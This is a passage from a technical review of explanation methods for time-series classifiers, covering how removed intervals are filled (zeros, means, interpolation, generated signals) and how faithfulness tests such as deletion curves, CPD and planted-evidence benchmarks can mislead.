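This is 5.7 for a single missing reading, 8.8 in the middle of a four-hour gap and 12.6 in the middle of a nine-hour gap. The readings on either side of a single missing one narrow down its value, whereas a long gap could have contained a steady heart rate, a slow recovery or another episode. The values used to fill a long gap also form a pattern of their own. A model may treat one odd reading as noise but could respond to four identical readings in a row.

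These artificial stretches make up much of the data that a Shapley calculation feeds to the model. With six intervals, 63 of the 64 combinations have at least one interval replaced.

### Six fillings for one episode

In the running example, the first patient's heart rate is 91 at hour 4 and 102 at hour 9, with the episode in between. The table shows invented replacement values for hours 5 to 8. The two models are the alarm that needs three readings above 110 and the earlier network, here called the rise detector, that fires when the heart rate rises by at least 25 within an hour.

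| Replacement | Hours 5 to 8 | Largest hourly rise | Alarm | Rise detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 118, 104, 121, 116 | 27 | Fires | Fires |
| Zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 102 | Silent | Fires |
| Mean | 80, 80, 80, 80 | 22 | Silent | Silent |
| Noise around the mean | 71, 94, 83, 66 | 36 | Silent | Fires |
| Linear interpolation | 93.2, 95.4, 97.6, 99.8 | 2.2 | Silent | Silent |
| Another patient's readings | 72, 74, 71, 73 | 29 | Silent | Fires |
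| Generated signal | 96, 94, 99, 103 | 5 | Silent | Silent |

For the alarm, the interval scores 1 with all six fillings. For the rise detector, it scores 1 with three fillings and 0 with the other three, because the latter create a new jump where the filling meets the real reading at hour 9.

**Zero** is the usual replacement, but its meaning depends on how the analyst prepared the data. If every channel has been rescaled to an average of zero, filling an interval with zero is the same as filling it with the channel's mean. On an ECG, zero is roughly the level between waves, so a short flat stretch looks ordinary between waves but looks like a missing heartbeat if it replaces the QRS complex.

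**The mean** comes in two versions. Mujkanovic and colleagues' global mean averages all values in a reference set and gives a flat line. Their local mean averages the values at each time step separately. If the series are single heartbeats aligned at their peaks, the local mean also contains a QRS complex, so removing the patient's QRS complex replaces it with an average one.

**Noise** avoids the flat line, but independent random readings fluctuate more from one moment to the next than a heart rate does. The score also varies between random draws of the noise.

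**Linear interpolation** draws a straight line between the readings on either side of the gap. Zhang and colleagues use it in CoLaX, their method for patterns whose meaning depends on context, to reduce jumps at the edges. But the line preserves any steady trend. If a patient's heart rate climbs evenly from 90 to 120, interpolation restores the climb exactly, so the interval scores 0 even if the model relies on the climb. Interpolation can also add evidence. Removing only hours 6 and 7 from the example gives 118, 117, 117 and 116, which is four high readings instead of three.

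CoLaX interpolates only the intervals it has selected as candidates. Its scores therefore add up to the difference between the original series and one with all the candidates interpolated, rather than an empty series. On ECG data, CoLaX had a slightly higher area under the precision-recall curve than ShapeX (0.741 against 0.723), but lower precision and recall when averaged over thresholds. These results don't show how much the interpolation contributed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores still depend on the replacement and that masked series may be unlike the training data.

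**Another series** supplies real readings, but the score then shows what distinguishes this patient from the donor, as Mujkanovic and colleagues explain, and it can miss evidence that both share. If the donor also had a fast heart rate at hours 5 to 8, the alarm would keep firing and the interval would score 0. Taking the donor from another class makes this less likely, and averaging over several donors reduces the influence of an unusual one.

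**A generated signal** comes from a second model, one of what the data usually look like. It can join both edges of the gap smoothly and vary as real readings do, but only if that model is good.

### What the model uses and what the data imply

Researchers call the set of inputs that could occur in real data the data manifold, and they call an input outside it off-manifold, or unnatural. The series with four zeros is off-manifold, since no patient's heart stops for four hours and then beats 102 times a minute. The rise detector does respond to this series, but its response is little evidence of how it behaves on real patients' data.

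Natural fillings have a drawback of their own, because they can bring the missing evidence back. Let $x_S$ be the readings that stay and $X_{\bar S}$ the readings that the software fills in. There are two common definitions of the output when only $S$ is present:

$$v_{\text{model}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{data}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

One method replaces the removed interval with readings drawn without regard to those that remain, and measures what the model uses. Another draws readings that fit those that remain, and measures what the data imply. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods give the same result only when the inputs are independent, which neighbouring readings rarely are.

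Suppose the software removes only hour 7, which the alarm depends on. Replacing the reading with a fixed value of 80 turns the alarm off, so hour 7 scores 1. The replacement could instead be drawn at random to fit the neighbouring readings, 104 and 116. Under the random-change model above, it would then average 110 and be above 110 half the time. The alarm stays on in those cases, so hour 7 scores only 1/2. The alarm uses the reading in the same way in both calculations, so the scores differ only because of the replacement.

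The second definition can also credit an input that the model ignores, such as the pulse from the finger clip. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* gives a real example, a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The second definition credited body mass index, which was not an input to the model, and the first gave it no credit.

The paper tested both definitions on two tasks. In one, hypothetical loan applicants changed their top-ranked characteristics to the average, and their predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from the first definition. In the other, a simulated drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the second definition found more of those 40. The paper therefore recommends the first definition for explaining a model and the second for learning about the world.

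Filling the gap independently of its surroundings is better for finding which interval a model relies on, but such fillings are often unnatural. To get both independence and naturalness, the designer of a method has to decide which properties of the interval to draw independently and which to fit to the surroundings.

### How GRAIL redraws a region

GRAIL, by Menadjiev and colleagues, makes this compromise by describing each region with a few features and generating a new curve from them:

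1. An encoder reads off the features. The default set is the region's average level, its slope, the size of its remaining fluctuations, and the height and position of its main peak or dip. For hours 5 to 8 of the heart-rate record, the level is 114.75, the slope is 1.1 per hour, and the main deviation is a dip of 10.2 at hour 6.
2. A present feature keeps its observed value. An absent feature gets a random value from a reference group, by default the same kind of region in normal cases.
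3. A generator draws a curve with these features that joins the signal on either side.
4. The classifier runs on the complete signal. The average of its log-odds over several draws is $v(S)$.

The generator is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. The default version starts with the line and peak that the features describe, then adds a random curve whose values at times $t$ and $t'$ have the covariance

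$$k(t,t') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(t-t')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here $s$ sets the size of the fluctuations, and $\ell$ sets how quickly the curve can change. By default $\ell$ is a quarter of the region's length, which is one hour in the example. Before the generator takes the surrounding signal into account, readings one hour apart have a correlation of 0.61, and readings three hours apart 0.01. The generator then fits the curve to the eight time steps on each side of the region.

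The players are the features, with each region as a block, and GRAIL calculates Owen values for them. A feature's contribution along one order of players is

$$f\big(x'(S\cup\{i\},\omega)\big) - f\big(x'(S,\omega)\big)$$

where $x'$ is the assembled signal and $\omega$ stands for all the random numbers that went into it. Using the same $\omega$ on both sides means that the difference comes from feature $i$ and not from a new random curve. With 128 orders, the ranking of regions on a synthetic example had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from the largest number of orders tried.

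A handful of features can't reproduce a region exactly, even when all of them are present. GRAIL reports the difference as a residual:

$$\rho = f(x) - v(N)$$

A large residual $\rho$ suggests that the features or the generator fit badly. To make the scores add up, GRAIL gives each region an extra player that restores whatever the features leave out. This brings $\rho$ to zero, but it assigns the unexplained part to a player that has no meaning to a reader. On engine-sensor data, the named features received only 18% of the total score with the default generator and about half with a generator that draws rougher curves.

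GRAIL explained one premature ventricular contraction, an abnormal early beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers, by both interval and feature. The QRS complex contributed 5.70 to the log-odds of the abnormal class, and 4.16 of that came from its raised level. In 31 of 40 such beats, the QRS complex had the largest total contribution. GRAIL typically took 12.6 seconds to explain a heartbeat. A network trained to predict its scores took 0.035 seconds, with a faithfulness of 0.776 compared with GRAIL's 0.828.

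Menadjiev and colleagues also tried drawing absent features to fit the ones that remained. The regions' scores didn't change, because GRAIL fits a region's features only to other features of the same region, and none of those remain when the whole region is absent. The result therefore doesn't show that the distinction between the model and the data is unimportant for intervals.

### The same explanations under two removal methods

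Menadjiev and colleagues tested GRAIL and twelve competitors with both generated replacements and spliced ones, which aren't fitted to their surroundings. The faithfulness scores are rank correlations, so a negative score means the classifier tended to respond less to the regions ranked higher.

| Data | Examples | Generated removal: GRAIL | Generated removal: best competitor | Spliced removal: GRAIL | Spliced removal: best competitor |
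|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic series | 30 | **0.872** | −0.114 | −0.184 | **0.568** |
| Synthetic series with patient-like variables | 30 | **0.921** | 0.646 | 0.219 | **0.385** |
| Heartbeats from two ECG databases | 100 | **0.828** | 0.662 | 0.374 | **0.517** |
| Heartbeats from LUDB | 20 | **0.657** | 0.463 | 0.535 | **0.611** |
| Engine sensor | 24 | **0.864** | 0.093 | 0.048 | **0.410** |
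| Semiconductor sensor | 24 | **0.542** | 0.113 | −0.079 | **0.335** |

GRAIL ranked first on all six datasets when intervals were removed with the generator, but on none when they were removed by splicing. On the synthetic series, integrated gradients had the best score with splicing (0.568) but scored −0.288 with the generator. On the heartbeats from two databases, KernelSHAP scored 0.662 with the generator and 0.478 with splicing.

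An explanation does better on a test that uses the same kind of removal, because the two then measure nearly the same thing. GRAIL scores a region by averaging the changes that occur when the generator redraws it, and the first test measures one of those changes. An explanation and a test can disagree when they use different kinds of removal. For the rise detector, an explanation that fills hours 5 to 8 with zeros gives those hours a score of 0, and a test that also uses zeros gives the same result. In a test that uses interpolation, removing those hours stops the detector from responding.

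Menadjiev and colleagues call this "teaching to the test" and report both columns for that reason. They conclude that GRAIL nearly matches other methods on real ECGs under spliced removal. This conclusion is generous, since eight of the twelve competitors scored higher than GRAIL on the heartbeats from two databases. GRAIL's lead under generated removal was statistically significant, but most of the samples are small.

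The synthetic series give a reason to doubt that the generated test is more trustworthy than the spliced one, even though its inputs are supposed to be realistic. The background of these series is independent noise from one time step to the next, and the generator draws smooth curves, which fit such noise poorly. The generator assigned real signal a lower probability on these series than on heartbeats with annotated regions, so GRAIL's largest lead is on data where its generator fits worse. If the spliced stretch comes from another series with the same kind of background, it may well look more natural than the generated one.

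Replacing the generator on the synthetic series narrowed the gap between the two tests:

| Generator | Generated removal | Spliced removal |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.662 | −0.092 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.610 | 0.335 |
| Diffusion model | 0.430 | 0.439 |

Both alternatives are neural networks that learn from data what regions look like. Menadjiev and colleagues see the narrowing as a disadvantage because it blurs the contrast between natural and unnatural removal. It could equally mean that the Gaussian process produced part of the contrast. The diffusion model also ran with far fewer orders and draws, so its 0.430 is probably too low.

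A separate check compared the generator's uncertainty with real signal. If the uncertainty were accurate, half of the real values would fall below the generator's median, a tenth below its 10% mark, and so on. In tests with 20 examples each, the largest differences from these percentages were 23 to 40 percentage points. Menadjiev and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the generator's error bars, although its average curves still led to high faithfulness scores. Poor calibration could also affect those scores, because $v(S)$ averages over many curves, and their spread determines how often they cross a threshold such as 110.

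Diffusion models may be better calibrated. *GenTS* (2026), a benchmark of generative models for time series, found that diffusion models filled in missing values best on all its datasets and gave well-calibrated uncertainty estimates. But its series had only 24 time steps, with a fifth of the values missing, so the result may not hold for long intervals.

### Filling with a healthy version

*CausalConceptTS* (Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2024) uses diffusion models to show how the choice of training data for the generator changes an explanation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps, here 200, until the missing segment fits the rest of the series. The paper compares a generator trained on all classes with generators trained on one class each.

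Let $f$ be the classifier's probability for the patient's disease. The first kind of score uses the generator trained on all classes:

$$\text{associational} = \log_2 f(X) - \log_2 \mathbb{E}\big[f(X \text{ with the segment redrawn})\big]$$

The second compares fillings from two generators, one trained only on patients with the disease and one trained only on healthy people:

$$\text{causal} = \log_2 \mathbb{E}\big[f(\text{diseased filling})\big] - \log_2 \mathbb{E}\big[f(\text{healthy filling})\big]$$

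The logarithm is base 2, so a score of 1 means that the first probability is twice the second. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff averaged across 40 fillings per series, though about 15 were usually enough.

Suppose a classifier gives an invented ECG a 90% probability of a heart attack, and the T wave is then removed. The rest of the trace still shows signs of a heart attack, so the generator trained on all classes mostly fills the gap with T waves typical of one. If these raise the average probability to 93%, the associational score is −0.05, as if the patient's T wave were slight evidence against the diagnosis. If healthy T waves lower the probability to 45% and diseased ones keep it at 90%, the causal score is 1.

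Such reversals occurred in their experiments. For a classifier that detects heart attacks in the lower wall of the heart, the T wave in lead III had a significantly negative associational score and a significantly positive causal one. For a drought classifier that uses six months of weather data, precipitation had the highest positive causal score, but its associational score was negative in several kinds of segment. The two scores agreed elsewhere, for example on the QRS complex in leads II, III and aVF, which counted towards a heart attack in both.

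Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff prefer the causal scores because they match the medical and meteorological literature better. This agreement is evidence that the scores are plausible, but not that they are faithful to the model. The associational score measures what the segment adds to what the rest of the series already implies, while the causal score measures how the output would differ if the segment looked healthy. Someone checking whether a classifier responds to abnormal T waves needs the causal score.

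Calling the explanation "causal" also requires assumptions about how a disease produces the signal, including that segment boundaries stay the same when the disease changes. This assumption fails for left bundle branch block, a conduction fault that widens the QRS complex, because a healthy QRS complex would have to fill the same wide gap. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff suggest replacing neighbouring segments together in such cases. They also acknowledge that a healthy segment inside a diseased recording is slightly unnatural, and that the healthy generator has to fit the segment to surroundings of a kind it wasn't trained on.

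## Measuring whether an explanation matches the model

In most tests of faithfulness, an analyst replaces part of a series, runs the model again and records how much the output changes, much as the explanation methods themselves do. An explanation does well if replacing the parts it scored highly changes the output more than replacing the rest. The tests differ in what is replaced, in what order, and in how they combine the outputs into one number. These choices can affect which explanation ranks first.

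### Deletion and insertion

Suppose a network has learned a soft version of the first alarm. It returns a probability of 0.9 when three of the readings from hours 5 to 8 are high, 0.4 when two are, 0.2 when one is and 0.1 when none are. The patient has high readings at hours 5, 7 and 8 but not at hour 6. Explanation A ranks the hours in the order 5, 7, 8, 6, and explanation B ranks them in the order 6, 5, 7, 8.

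A deletion test replaces the readings in ranked order, setting each to 80. An insertion test starts with all four readings set to 80 and restores them in the same order. The horizontal axis used to measure the area runs from 0 to 1.

| Readings replaced or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, deletion | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| A, insertion | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
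| B, deletion | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| B, insertion | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.30 |

A good ranking has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. AUC Difference is the insertion area minus the deletion area, which gives 0.20 for A and −0.20 for B. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* describes 1 as the ideal value, but no ranking of these four readings can score higher than A. The highest possible score depends on the model, so an explanation that scores 0.40 on one network isn't necessarily better than one that scores 0.20 on another.

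Two simpler scores judge a selected part $S$ instead of a whole ranking:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = v(N) - v(N \setminus S), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = v(N) - v(S)$$

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure how necessary and how sufficient the selected intervals are. Comprehensiveness should be high, and sufficiency, despite its name, should be close to zero. Selecting hours 5 and 7 gives a comprehensiveness of 0.7 and a sufficiency of 0.5. Selecting the interval from hour 5 to hour 8 gives 0.8 and 0. Selecting only the three high readings, which leaves out hour 6, gives the same scores. Because neither score penalizes extra readings, comparisons need selections of equal size.

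Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues introduced InterpretTime in 2023, and later studies of time-series explanations have often used it. For a series of shares from 5% to 100%, it corrupts the top-ranked share of the readings in one copy of the series and the remaining readings in another, by default with random noise. It then calculates the relative drop in the probability $S$ of the originally predicted class:

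$$\bar S = \frac{S(X) - S(\bar X)}{S(X)}$$

One summary score is the area under the curve of these drops for the top-ranked readings. The other, an F-score, combines the results for high-ranked and low-ranked readings.

InterpretTime skips readings with zero or negative scores. This matters more for intervals than for cells, because if two of four equal intervals have negative scores, the test skips half of the series. AUC Difference ranks by absolute score, so it includes these readings.

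The original procedure also adds noise during training so that corrupted series resemble the network's training data. *An Empirical Evaluation* omitted this step because it lowered the accuracy of classifiers other than deep networks. Without it, MiniRocket's accuracy on the hand-movement data, with the average series as the replacement value, dipped slightly as corruption increased, then rose again. Such a curve can't be interpreted with a test that equates importance with falling output.

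### Effects that cancel

Suppose a model's output is 0.5 plus the effects of four readings: +0.3, −0.3, +0.05 and +0.05. Explanation C correctly ranks the two large effects first, and explanation D ranks the two small ones first. Removing C's top two readings together leaves the output at 0.6 because their effects cancel. Removing D's top two lowers it to 0.5, so D scores higher if the score is how much the output changes.

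Jang and colleagues therefore remove readings one at a time and add up the size of every change. Let $x_k^{\uparrow}$ be the series without its $k$ highest-ranked readings, $x_k^{\downarrow}$ the series without its $k$ lowest-ranked ones, and $F$ the list of class probabilities. The cumulative prediction difference (CPD) and cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) are

$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\|F(x_k^{\uparrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow})\big\|_1, \qquad \mathrm{CPP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\|F(x_k^{\downarrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\downarrow})\big\|_1$$

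CPD should be high and CPP low. With two readings removed, the output moves by 0.3 and back again for C, a total of 0.6, and by only 0.1 for D. (With two classes the formula doubles both figures, because one probability falls whenever the other rises.)

On the intensive-care mortality model, the two ways of testing agreed on which two methods were weakest but ranked the other four very differently:

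| Method | Share of predictions unchanged after removing the top 10% (lower is better) | CPD for the top 50 readings (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, ranked with signs | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by size | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |

Jang and colleagues regard the first column as flawed, because a method can do well just by grouping effects of the same sign. But if a doctor wants to know only which readings support the prediction, the ranking with signs is the right one to test. CPD instead tests whether a method finds the readings that move the output in either direction.

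CPD has weaknesses too. If the output only falls as readings are removed, the intermediate values cancel and CPD depends only on the first and last outputs. Explanations A and B for the soft alarm both reach a total fall of 0.8 after four removals, although A is clearly better. CPD distinguishes them only if the test stops early, for example after two removals, when the falls are 0.7 and 0.5. Jang and colleagues also warn that alternating between readings with positive and negative effects can inflate CPD, because it counts every change in the output.

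For intervals, CPD also depends on how many readings are removed at once. Suppose an interval has four readings with additive effects of 0.5, −0.5, 0.4 and −0.3. Removing them one at a time and summing the absolute changes in output gives 1.7, while removing them together changes the output by only 0.1. A CPD calculated by removing single readings is therefore not comparable with one calculated by removing whole intervals.

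### Why an interval's score needs dividing by its length

Deletion tests, InterpretTime and CPD usually rank single cells, so an explanation by intervals needs converting before testing. The obvious conversion gives every time step the score of its interval, which can rank steps in long intervals too high. Suppose one interval scores 0.6 over 30 time steps and another scores 0.3 over 5. The steps in the long interval each get 0.6 and are deleted first, even though they contribute only 0.02 each on average, compared with 0.06 for steps in the short interval.

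If removing part of an interval removes the same part of its effect, the two orders give these results:

| Deleted first | Drop after 5 steps | Drop after 30 steps | Drop after 35 steps | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long interval | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Short interval | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.54 |

The explanation is the same in both rows, and only the conversion has changed. Copying the scores also breaks their total, since the 30 steps of the long interval add up to 18 instead of 0.6. Dividing the score by the length fixes both problems:

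$$\phi_t = \frac{\phi_S}{|S|} \quad \text{for every time step } t \text{ in interval } S$$

*An Empirical Evaluation* compared its InterpretTime results with and without this division, which improved them in the great majority of cases. The gains were largest for the methods that cut series into very uneven pieces, and on the eye-movement and star data, where the pieces were most uneven. When the pieces were equal in length, almost nothing changed, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't affect the ranking. Part of the gain follows from the design of the test, because the test favours the largest drop per removed step and the division ranks pieces by exactly that.

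The division suits a test that counts removed steps, but a reader who wants to know which episode contributed most to the prediction should see the long interval first, with its total of 0.6.

It also leaves all the steps within an interval tied. If a deletion test stops after 10% of the series, it may remove only half of an interval, and which steps it removes depends on how the software breaks ties. For the soft alarm, removing hours 5 and 6 lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.4, and removing hours 7 and 8 lowers it to 0.2, although the explanation doesn't distinguish between the two halves.

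### Evidence planted by the designer

With synthetic data, a designer can place the evidence and check whether an explanation finds it. Let $G$ be the cells with planted evidence and $E$ the cells that the explanation highlights. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap G|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{|E \cap G|}{|E \cup G|}$$

If the designer of the alarm data marks hours 5 to 8 as evidence, three explanations of the first patient's alarm score as follows:

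| Highlighted hours | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 7 and 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 to 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 to 9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

The two intervals have a larger overlap than the three cells that set off the alarm. A test that plants evidence in contiguous blocks therefore favours interval explanations.

For graded scores, Höllig and colleagues use two measures. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the $|G|$ highest-scored cells that lie in $G$. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total score that lies in $G$. A map with its whole score at hour 8 has perfect mass accuracy, although it misses most of the evidence. On their 120 synthetic datasets, mass accuracy was lower on average than rank accuracy, so the methods often found planted cells but also gave much of the score to others. Both were lower with several channels than with one.

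Höllig and colleagues also check scores directly against the model. They replace random sets of cells and correlate the summed scores of each set with the change in output. This works for sets of whole intervals too, but correct scores don't guarantee a perfect correlation. For the original alarm with four high readings, the Shapley values are 0.25 each. Over all 16 sets of these readings, the correlation between the summed Shapley values and the changes in output is only 0.81, because the alarm isn't additive.

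A more basic difficulty with planted evidence is that a network may learn to use something else. In *AnchorMoE*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026) generated series of 128 time steps on four channels and inserted 16-step shapes that depend on the class. In two of the four datasets, they also shifted the last channel slightly according to class but did not mark the shift as evidence. A network could use the shift, and a faithful explanation would then spread over the whole series and lose precision.

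Plain gradients scored below random guessing on those two datasets. Their area under the precision-recall curve was 0.148 on one, against 0.199 for random scores, and 0.317 on the other, against 0.389. Gradients beat random scores on both remaining datasets, which lack the shift. The network may have relied partly on the shift, which would explain the difference, but Xie and colleagues did not test that explanation.

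Their classifier, also called AnchorMoE, adds up a contribution from each short patch of the series, so its explanation is part of its calculation. These contributions scored 0.584 on the dataset where gradients scored 0.148. Even exact contributions may not match the results of a deletion test, because the patches share a fixed total weight and removing one changes how much the others contribute.

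Some tests on real data also measure the data more than the model. Xie and colleagues trained a new classifier on only the 20% of time steps with the highest scores. On a set of handwritten characters, it reached 93.8% accuracy with the steps AnchorMoE chose and 77.1% with randomly chosen steps. High accuracy shows that the chosen steps contain enough information to learn the classes, but the original model might have used other steps. Their comparison of removing the highest-ranked steps first with removing the lowest-ranked first separated AnchorMoE from random scoring much more clearly, with results of 0.620 and 0.007. Jang and colleagues raise a related objection to accuracy-based tests: if a model relies on something misleading, removing it can make the model more accurate.

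### Bird outlines as time series

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, take the correct answer from the model's behaviour instead of the designer's plan:

1. Start with a drawing of an artificial bird made of separate parts, such as a beak, a tail and wings, and reduce it to a silhouette.
2. Follow the outline and record each point's distance from the centre. This gives a series of up to 1,251 time steps, in which each visible part of the outline covers an interval.
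3. Train a classifier to recognise 47 kinds of bird from these series.
4. Erase one part from the drawing, trace the outline again with the same centre, and record the change in the classifier's output. That change is the part's true importance.

The method avoids the usual problem with replacement values because a series without the wings is the outline of a wingless bird, rather than a normal outline with a flat line in the middle. The classifier's F1 score was only 0.63, but that doesn't invalidate the test, because the recorded changes show how this classifier behaves, whether or not its predictions are correct.

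Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared five explainers by how closely their distribution of importance matched the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. RISE, which hides random smooth stretches of the series, scored 0.522, and LIME scored 0.442. Two versions of TSHAP, the sliding-window method, scored 0.424 and 0.386. KernelSHAP, with single time steps as players, scored 0.007. They suggest that treating time steps as independent was one cause of KernelSHAP's low score. It can't be the only cause, because LIME also varied single time steps and still scored higher than both versions of TSHAP.

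Their ground truth has the same limitation as occlusion. It erases one part at a time, so if either the tail or the beak alone is enough to recognise a bird, both get a true importance of zero. Shapley values would divide the importance between them, and the test would count that as an error. Every time step within a part also gets the same true importance, so the test favours smooth explanations.

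### Scores that depend on the predicted class

The soft alarm gives "no alarm" a probability of 0.9 for a patient whose heart rate stays near 80. If a deletion test replaces the readings with 80, the probability stays the same whatever order they are replaced in, so every explanation gets the same result. The test can judge explanations of why an alarm went off, but not of why it didn't.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found the same pattern in trained networks. They used two kinds of convolutional network, five attribution methods and four public datasets, with 300 test series per class. They replaced up to half of each series in steps of 2%, once with the most relevant readings first and once with the least relevant first. The degradation score is the average gap between the two curves:

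$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(P^{\text{least first}}_i - P^{\text{most first}}_i\big)$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability of the class after the $i$-th replacement. Explanation A for the soft alarm scores 0.20, and any explanation for the quiet patient scores 0.

To expose such gaps, they subtract half the difference between the two classes' average scores from the overall average score. When both classes have the same number of series, the result is the lower of the two class averages. The table shows their results for occlusion on the InceptionTime network, with zeros as the replacement values. The last column is calculated from the other two.

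| Dataset | Average score | Adjusted score (lower class) | Implied score of the higher class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | −0.001 | about 0.41 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 | about 0.19 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.016 | about 0.54 |

The respectable average therefore came almost entirely from one class. On the fourth dataset, which has seven classes, the adjustment lowered the score from 0.269 to 0.162, but averaging over all pairs can hide large gaps between some classes.

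The replacement value mattered just as much. On Wafer, the same occlusion scores for the same network got 0.278, a good result, when zeros replaced the readings, but −0.204, which is worse than useless, when random noise did. Baer and colleagues suspect that networks associate certain values with certain classes, so a supposedly neutral replacement can be evidence for one of them. If so, the average also depends on the mix of classes in the test set.

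Perhaps the explanations really were worse for one class. To check, the same group planted the evidence themselves. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), each series has 150 time steps of noise and one pattern at a random position: a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a slope. In four datasets the pattern is twice as tall in class 1 as in class 0. In the other four it is twice as long, at 60 steps instead of 30. They compared the degradation score with the area under the precision-recall curve, adjusted so that random guessing gets 0:

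$$\text{AUC-PR}' = \frac{\text{AUC-PR} - p}{1 - p}$$

where $p$ is the share of time steps in the pattern.

Explanations matched the planted pattern better for class 1 than for class 0 in seven of the eight datasets. For sine waves of different heights, the average score was 0.53 for class 1 and 0.22 for class 0. But the degradation score was better for class 0 in six of the eight datasets. The two measures were almost unrelated for individual series, with average rank correlations between −0.18 and 0.29 depending on dataset and class.

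The degradation test removed as many steps as the pattern was long, so in four datasets it removed twice as many from class 1 series as from class 0 series. This difference can't account for the whole reversal, since at least two of the six datasets that favoured class 0 had patterns of equal length. Every series in these datasets also contains a pattern, so a series with its pattern removed belongs to neither class, and the network's response to it may be an accident of training.

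The planted pattern isn't a perfect standard either. When the classes differed in how long the level stayed raised, both networks classified every test series correctly, yet for the longer pattern the explanations matched the planted region no better than chance. Baer and colleagues think the methods highlight the points where the level changes. The two edges are enough to tell a long raised stretch from a short one, so a network can classify the series without using the middle. An explanation that showed only the edges could therefore be entirely faithful to the network and still have poor recall.

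### Whether coarser units cost faithfulness

In the tests of CGS-Mask, strips, which are coarser units, did slightly better than single cells. Shapley values for business records gave a more mixed result.

In *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring*, Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues (2026) compared single events with segments on business records, which are sequences of events at irregular times. Their network reads the first 30 events of a loan application and predicts whether it will end in acceptance or cancellation. They computed Shapley values for single events and for two kinds of segment. They cut the first kind where the distribution of events shifts, and used PELT to cut the second where one activity rarely follows another, for example between validating an application and creating an offer.

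They then replaced the top-ranked units, up to 40% of the events, and divided the change in the network's score by the original score. The table also shows the relative change after replacing the low-ranked units, which should be small.

| Unit | Acceptance: top-ranked | Acceptance: low-ranked | Cancellation: top-ranked | Cancellation: low-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single events | 0.909 | 0.525 | **0.832** | **0.005** |
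| Segments by distribution | **1.352** | 0.329 | 0.773 | **0.005** |
| Segments by rare transitions | 1.278 | **0.233** | 0.769 | 0.008 |

Both kinds of segment did worse than single events for predicted cancellations. They did better for predicted acceptances, on both the top-ranked and the low-ranked units. Sahatova and colleagues conclude that single events are somewhat more faithful, which fits only the result for cancellations.

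The acceptance figures should be read with caution, though. The network's score is close to 0 for these cases, so dividing by it magnifies small changes. A rise from 0.05 to 0.12 counts as a change of 1.4, while a fall from 0.95 to 0.15 counts as 0.84. The spread across acceptance cases was also about 0.8, roughly twice the difference between the units.

It is also unclear whether the test removed the same number of events each time. It replaced 12 single events, or 40% of the 30, but five segments. Segments cut at rare transitions contained at least 3.4 events on average, so five of average length would cover at least 17 events. If the test did remove more events with these segments, their lower score for cancellations is stronger evidence against them, and their higher score for acceptances is weaker evidence for them. The segments by distribution had two events on average, so five would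 cover only about 10, and their lead for acceptances doesn't have this problem.

On a second set of records, from a Dutch municipality, the units scored nearly the same. For one predicted class, the top-ranked scores were 0.973 with single events and 0.972 with segments cut at rare transitions. Those segments averaged only about two events, so they hardly differed from single events. The study shows that meaningful segments can score below single events, but it does not show that coarser units generally do.

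### A fair comparison of cells and intervals

Contiguous and scattered removals do different damage even when nobody has used an explanation to choose them. Linear interpolation restores a single missing reading almost perfectly but can flatten a whole episode. Random noise in scattered cells, on the other hand, adds spikes all over the series. Each kind of explanation therefore needs its own random control, with the same number of cells in the same arrangement. The figures below are invented:

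| Explanation | Drop after removing its selection | Drop after removing a random selection of the same shape | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cells | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Intervals | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The intervals cause the larger drop, but the cells gain more from having been chosen by an explanation.

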